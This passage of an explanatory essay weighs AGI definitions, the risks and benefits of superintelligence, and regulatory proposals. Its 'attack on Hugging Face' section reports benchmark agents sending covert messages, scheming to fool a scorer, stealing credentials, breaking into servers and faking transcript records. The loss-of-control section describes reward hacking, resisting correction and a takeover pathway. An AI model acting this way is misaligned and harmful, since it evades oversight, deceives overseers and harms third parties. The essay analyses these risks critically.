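| Marcus–Brundage test | Not met | Nobody has shown success on eight of the ten tasks |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Someone who thinks "breadth" includes remembering last month's work could reject the verdict for Chen and colleagues. A supporter of the charter definition could say the Remote Labor Index samples too little of the economy to settle the matter, although its results don't show that machines outperform people at most work.

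The models generally do well on definitions that require a wide range of abilities, and badly on those that require dependable work across whole jobs. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, suggests that one answer won't satisfy everyone because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

Several of the "untested" verdicts could change without any new technology. For example, anyone could grade a current model on the ten domains to find out whether long-term memory is still a serious weakness. Testing for "Competent AGI" would take more work, because someone would first have to choose the tasks and pay enough skilled adults to do them.

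## Would building AGI do more good than harm?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how much good and how much harm powerful AI could do. Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build it. The benefits and dangers are hard to separate, because a machine that could do decades of medical research in a few years could probably do great damage too. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, since many researchers expect AGI to lead to it.

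### Faster medicine and the cost of delay

Amodei avoids the term AGI and describes a system more capable than most definitions of it require. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a shortage of ingenuity limits how often they happen. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Millions of able researchers working in parallel might make such discoveries ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. His guesses for that period include an end to most cancer, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of about 150 years. Experiments on cells and animals would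 still take time, so he doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year.

These are openly guesses, and Anthropic gains if investors believe them. The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s couldn't know which of many bacterial curiosities would matter. Trials of drugs against ageing might take decades to show whether people live longer, so Amodei thinks researchers would first need reliable early signs of ageing. But even doubling the pace of medical progress would save an enormous number of lives.

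In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die within months, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If $x$ is the chance of that, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when:

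$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The simplest model offers a choice only between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk each year, and calculates how long to wait:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
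|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once engineers have the finished system to study, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

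The answers change if people care less about distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the risk is 50% and safety does not improve, launching AGI is never worthwhile. Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the bet would not change their life expectancy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not present his case for haste as a complete verdict, and stresses in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that there are other important factors. The paper's models count only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and anyone who considers that a loss has a reason to be more cautious.

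### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

AGI could also make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for this. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger from those years arrive at once, and that survivors' consumption then stays the same forever.

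Society should keep using the AI until:

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

- $g$ is the growth from each year of use, here 10%.
- $\delta$ (delta) is the chance of extinction from each year of use.
- $c$ is consumption per person, with today's level set to 1.
- $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so $v$, the ratio of the two, is now roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, $g/\delta$ is 10, and society should continue until $v$ reaches 10. $v$ rises as people get richer because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying.

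How fast wellbeing rises with consumption depends on $\gamma$ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When $\gamma$ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

| $\gamma$ | $v(c)$ | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
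|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6+\ln c$ | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | $7c-1$ | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | $6.5c^2-0.5$ | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If $\gamma$ is 2, for example, $7c-1$ reaches 10 when $c$ is 11/7, or about 1.57. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. That is less than $v$, which is already 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all in any of the three cases. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

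A second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start, and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk when $\gamma$ is 2. On Jones's scale, wellbeing today is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Risking 6 to gain 1 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would take people towards the ceiling anyway, which halves the largest acceptable risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

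Longer lives make much more difference in the model than extra consumption. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Anyone who wants to justify a large risk therefore has to show that AGI would greatly extend people's lives, and that safer research couldn't do so nearly as soon.

Jones leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and later corrected a coding error that had hidden cases in which pausing is best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, because humanity could recover from losing 10% of people but not from extinction.

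### Loss of control

Engineers train an LLM by rewarding some of its outputs, not by writing goals into it, so it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, such as passing tests instead of writing code that works. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a very capable system might resist correction, because being switched off or given a different goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. Acquiring more computers and hiding its mistakes would also help with almost any goal, so the system could become dangerous without being hostile to people.

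Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in 2023 that a system trained to obtain rewards might seize control of the mechanism that provides them, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a global ban.

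Critics reply that developers can find and fix such faults in weaker systems first, train models to accept correction, and use other models to monitor them. They add that an agent with an hour-long task has little use for lasting power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system might behave well while people can still stop it and differently once they can't, so developers would get only one attempt at the case that matters. This is a serious problem for testing, but nobody has shown that training must produce such a system, so the argument supports serious concern more than near-certainty.

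### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about loss of control in real systems comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks had accidentally been made impossible.

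OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents shared a store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there as folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's scorer did not do this. Agents therefore organised large projects to fool the scorer. On 10 July, one found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part.

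According to METR, the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the record showed one command but the computer had run another. METR also reports that at least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the files that others were uploading to be malicious.

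This is strong evidence for part of the loss-of-control argument. The agents pursued a slightly wrong goal, a passing score, by means that nobody had approved, and some tampered with records that people might use to check on them. After agents abused the same store in June, OpenAI tried to fix the problem by wiping the store on 6 July, and restarted the tests the next day. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages there again.

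The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will try to take over. When agents discussed faking their transcripts, they wrote about deceiving the scorer rather than people. OpenAI had turned off filters that would probably have blocked much of the hacking, and about 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release. Many agents stopped on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face ended the attack the next day by locking out the rest.

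METR's investigation had important limits. OpenAI could remove confidential details and chose the dates covered, which left out a later break-in to its own systems. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

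Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, offers a more alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra compares the attack with the simpler cheating of six months earlier and feels that it is more than halfway to a full AI takeover. After another such jump, agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

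One commenter asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the test machines from the internet. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be right, but it isn't very reassuring, because in the argument about slightly wrong goals, trying hard to complete a task is enough to cause harm. "Halfway" is harder to assess, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover.

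### Wages and bargaining power

AI could also do great harm while obeying its owners perfectly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work, but AGI could do the other work too. If a machine could do an hour of an accountant's work for $2, employers would have little reason to pay a human much more. Retraining wouldn't help if machines were equally cheap in other jobs. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could replace the strikers.

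Some economists reply that there will always be work for people, because machines will concentrate on whatever they do best. This may be true while computing power is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. A better reply is that a much richer society could give everyone an income from taxes or from shares in AI companies. But workers would have to win that income through politics after losing much of their economic leverage.

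### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government or company with obedient AI soldiers and officials would not face such refusals. In 1997, Gubrud warned of a similar danger between countries, which could rearm rapidly.

Rival companies and countries can limit each other's power as long as their AI systems are about equally good. But a small lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. Making the best systems available to everyone would reduce this danger, but it would also give them to criminals and terrorists. Preventing misuse can therefore conflict with preventing concentrated power.

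### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society even if nobody seized power and no AI rebelled. Governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's work. A state would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated if it were funded by taxes on AI profits rather than taxes on those citizens.

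Competition could then push people out of decisions. A firm that requires human approval at every step will lose business to a faster rival, so managers may hand over control even if they would all prefer to keep it. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. People might remain comfortable but decide very little. In a worse outcome, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and people can no longer afford basic necessities.

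Countries that live on oil revenue provide a rough comparison. Many have authoritarian governments, as this argument would lead us to expect. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of this incentive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But people who lose their jobs will still have votes, at least for a time, and could use them to slow automation or demand a share of the profits. AI advisers might even help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to weaken these defences too. They explain how this could happen but don't show that it is likely.

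### What AI researchers expect

The late-2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

Separate groups of respondents also estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about future advances in AI, but 10% when it was about people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey shows that many researchers took the danger seriously, but its percentages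 are poor estimates of how likely the disaster is.

### Probabilities, values and who bears the risk

A 5% risk is almost exactly Jones's limit for someone with a $\gamma$ of 2 who expects fast growth but no medical benefits. If the same person expects AI to halve the death rate as well, the limit rises to 29%. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to build AGI. This matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a risk above 97% is too high even in Bostrom's simplest model.

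Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more, because extinction would destroy all of it. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk can rise instead. With infinite consumption, a halved death rate and a $\gamma$ of 2, it rises from 30% to 91%, because a larger number of future people would also live longer.

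People alive today also have different interests. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 70 years left should accept only 22%. Bostrom says people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from moving quickly. Jones similarly finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

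However, patients who choose risky surgery risk only their own lives, while the companies building AGI would be risking everyone's. Bostrom and Jones also assume that everyone shares in the benefits. If AGI takes away poor people's wages and bargaining power, they may face the same risk of extinction as its owners but gain much less if things go well.

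## Should AGI be the goal, and should anyone be allowed to pursue it?

AGI could be a poor research goal even if it turned out to be safe. Researchers who aim for it may pass over smaller projects that would help people sooner, or work towards something they can't recognise or test. Whether governments should let companies pursue AGI is a separate question, and it is pressing for people who would share the risk without having agreed to it.

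### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word and assume they want the same thing | News reports that mention AGI as if everyone agreed what it was |
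| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | A claim that a model has "imagination" because it links objects with their surroundings |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers present a choice about values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or money, not merit, decides which goals catch on | Competing for the top score on popular benchmarks |
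| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions | Papers that praise generality without defining it |
| Normalized Exclusion | People outside AI research have no say in its goals | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without consulting those experts |

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and let more people help choose them, including users and the workers who label training data. Specific goals are easier to check. For example, a hospital can check whether an AI tool has halved the number of fractures its doctors miss on X-rays, but nobody can check in the same way whether a project has brought AGI closer.

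The history of neural networks supports the second recommendation. Most researchers neglected them for decades, while industry favored programs made of handwritten rules. The few who persisted developed the approach behind today's LLMs. But some of them, such as Geoffrey Hinton, wanted to understand how the brain works, which is not a very specific goal. A field that pursues many goals should probably have room for some vague and ambitious ones, including AGI.

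Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, and the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. That is a better aim, but it is no more specific than AGI. They acknowledge that the traps exist even without AGI as a goal, and they don't measure how much worse that goal makes them.

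### Testing a machine that is meant to do anything

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make two further criticisms in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). First, they argue that seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL, inspired much of the effort to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. The movements include transhumanism, which aims to enhance people with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

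Some evidence supports the first link. Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, and cosmism is one of the seven movements. But McCarthy and Minsky proposed building generally intelligent machines in 1955, before most of these movements existed. The origin of a goal also doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Someone can want AGI in order to cure cancer without accepting any of the seven.

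Gebru and Torres's second criticism is that engineers cannot specify and test a system that is supposed to work in any environment, because it has no standard operating conditions. The designers of a bridge, by contrast, can specify what it must carry and in what winds, and then check that it can. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

One reply is that people are general too, and we already license them for one job at a time. A doctor's exam doesn't cover flying a plane. Regulators could similarly approve a general model for transcribing medical notes but not for prescribing drugs. This would work for intended uses, but regulators would learn much less about what an autonomous system might do on its own initiative, as when OpenAI's agents left a hacking test to attack Hugging Face.

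### Milestones and the Turing Trap

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that there is no threshold of ability at which AI will suddenly transform the world. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which worked visibly and had immediate consequences. Businesses take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, so the economy might hardly change on the day a machine qualified as AGI. If we defined AGI by its economic effects, we would recognise it only long after it was built.

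The disagreement in September 2026 over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI fits this argument fairly well. But the argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on businesses adopting AI. A model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as someone runs it. AI that speeds up AI research could matter long before most firms learn to use it.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to the goal of imitating people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he imagines that inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then. People would have had plenty of clay pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains in living standards since then came from doing new things rather than doing old things with less labour.

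Brynjolfsson also argues that people keep their bargaining power when machines assist them but lose it when machines replace them. He thinks researchers, managers and governments all favour replacement too much. In 2021, for example, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages but only 20% on long-term capital gains.

Whether an AI tool assists workers or replaces them depends partly on the market. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies helped them solve about 15% more problems an hour. If the number of customer problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer workers, even though the tool only assists them. If better support attracts more customers, the company may need more workers. Designers who choose to build an assistant therefore can't guarantee that it will protect jobs.

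### Narrow tools and machines that don't act

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because resources are limited, and they compare AI to biology, where an organism that can live in many environments is rarely the best suited to any of them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be general but have no goals of its own and no ability to act. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. Scientists could use it for research, or engineers could use it to check an AI agent's actions and block any that seemed too dangerous.

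The system would have to block actions with even a very small chance of serious harm. If it blocked only those with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance, an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each just below this limit, would still cause about one serious harm a day.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties. Familiar systems have one or two of them:

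| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Agent that can do most office work alone | High | High | High |

Aguirre would restrict systems like the last one. Their developers would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody had been careless. He also suggests capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

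Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals share a weakness. Software can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step and carrying out the answer. The chatbot and the office agent in the table could contain the same LLM. A ban on autonomy would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers build it.

### Why general systems and agents keep winning

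General systems have often beaten specialised ones at their own tasks. A general-purpose LLM was the best system overall in the 2025 translation competition. In 2023, Bloomberg announced a language model trained largely on financial documents, but OpenAI's general model GPT-4 soon did better on several financial tests. Knowledge from one field can help in another, and a company that sells one model for many purposes can afford to spend far more on it than on a specialised model.

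Specialised programs still outperform LLMs where the task is narrow and success is easy to define, as in chess. But an LLM can run a chess program when it needs one, so customers don't have to choose between the two.

Competition favours autonomy too. An AI that only gives advice needs someone to read its suggestions and carry them out, which takes time and wages. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), adding that systems learn better when they can choose what to try. A company that sold only tools would probably lose customers to one that sold agents. This suggests that voluntary restraint won't last without rules that also bind competitors, though it doesn't show that agents are better for society.

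### The 2025 statement and public opinion

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office published a draft bill that quoted the statement and would stop the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

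The statement is about systems that far outperform everyone at nearly all mental tasks, so it doesn't forbid human-level AGI. It also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agreed. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once engineers have the finished system to study, the first condition might be hard to meet during the ban.

The institute also polled 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a safety test. Requiring proof of safety is also easy to support when the question doesn't mention the drawbacks of waiting.

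In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a YouGov poll in Britain that year, 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The polls show broad support for rules and slower development, but less for a ban.

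### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill. The bill has not become law.

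The ban's scope could depend on whether it covers AI that matches human performance or only AI that exceeds it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A machine that only matches people is AGI, not superintelligence, and if Chen and colleagues were right in *Nature*, companies were already selling such machines. However, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the unveiled bill as banning AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", which is a higher threshold.

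The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw existing systems.

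Roll Call reports that another listed characteristic is the capacity to deceive humans. Read literally, this would cover GPT-4.5, which convinced most judges in a Turing test that it was a person.

Supporters might welcome this result, since they want to stop companies from going further. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some existing models might be kept in a weaker form. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, so users and developers would need to know which systems remained legal.

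A vague definition is a particular problem in a criminal law, because American courts can refuse to enforce the law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In a trial about whether a model matched human abilities, the prosecution could call Chen as an expert and the defence could call Marcus, and both would be sincere. A regulator who expected to lose such cases might stop bringing them, or bring them only against unpopular companies.

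Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites a reply from Roman Yampolskiy, who tried to define AI-completeness. He argues that laws often rely on experts to interpret unclear categories, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. He is right that a law doesn't need perfect definitions. But judges who decide whether a driver was reckless can look at thousands of earlier cases, and there are none for superintelligence. The need to act early is a better reason to ban specific dangerous abilities than to ban a level of intelligence.

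### Triggers that regulators could measure

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that nobody can apply a rule triggered by AGI until someone fixes what AGI means. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by leaving the term out and using something they can measure:

| Trigger | What regulators would measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Number of operations used to train the model | More efficient methods make the limit outdated |
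| Dangerous abilities | Success at tasks such as breaking into a protected network | The model may do worse in tests than in real use |
| Research speed | How much faster AI research goes with the model's help | Regulators would depend on company records |
| Autonomy | How long the system may act without approval, and what it can access | Users can change this after release |

Some laws already use the first trigger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law applies to models above 10²⁶. Companies can calculate these numbers before training starts. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years, a model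 as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁵, which is below the California limit.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed combining a computation limit with tests of ability. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), models above the limit would have to undergo independent tests for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release. The limit wouldn't have to be a good measure of danger, because it would only determine which models to test.

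The tests would need exact rules. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70% to 100% with different software around it, so a company could stay below a legal limit by testing with the weaker software. A regulator could prevent this by testing each model with the best available software around it. Testing only before release would also miss dangers inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running.

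Research speed is harder to measure, but it can be estimated. Reason reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A law could limit that figure instead of leaving a court to decide what "greatly accelerate" means. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That bill would need such a number, because the current one never defines the term.

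### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

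*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, calls the essay in which Amodei announced the delay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The delay applied to one training run at one company, Anthropic, whose smaller experiments continued. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to prevent a theft or fix a fault.

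Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but it is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous one.

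Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months after each AI model. This rough extrapolation relies on two results from one uncertain model, but it shows how far the current promise falls short of Amodei's aim.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require independent testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition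 allowed.

Many people inside the companies want governments to make such an agreement possible. In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the United States to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, but not asking for an immediate slowdown. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported.

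An international agreement would need measurable limits even more than a national law would, because rivals have little reason to trust each other's judgement about what counts as AGI. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use. They would find it much harder to check what a secret model can do, or to detect a new method that needs far fewer chips.
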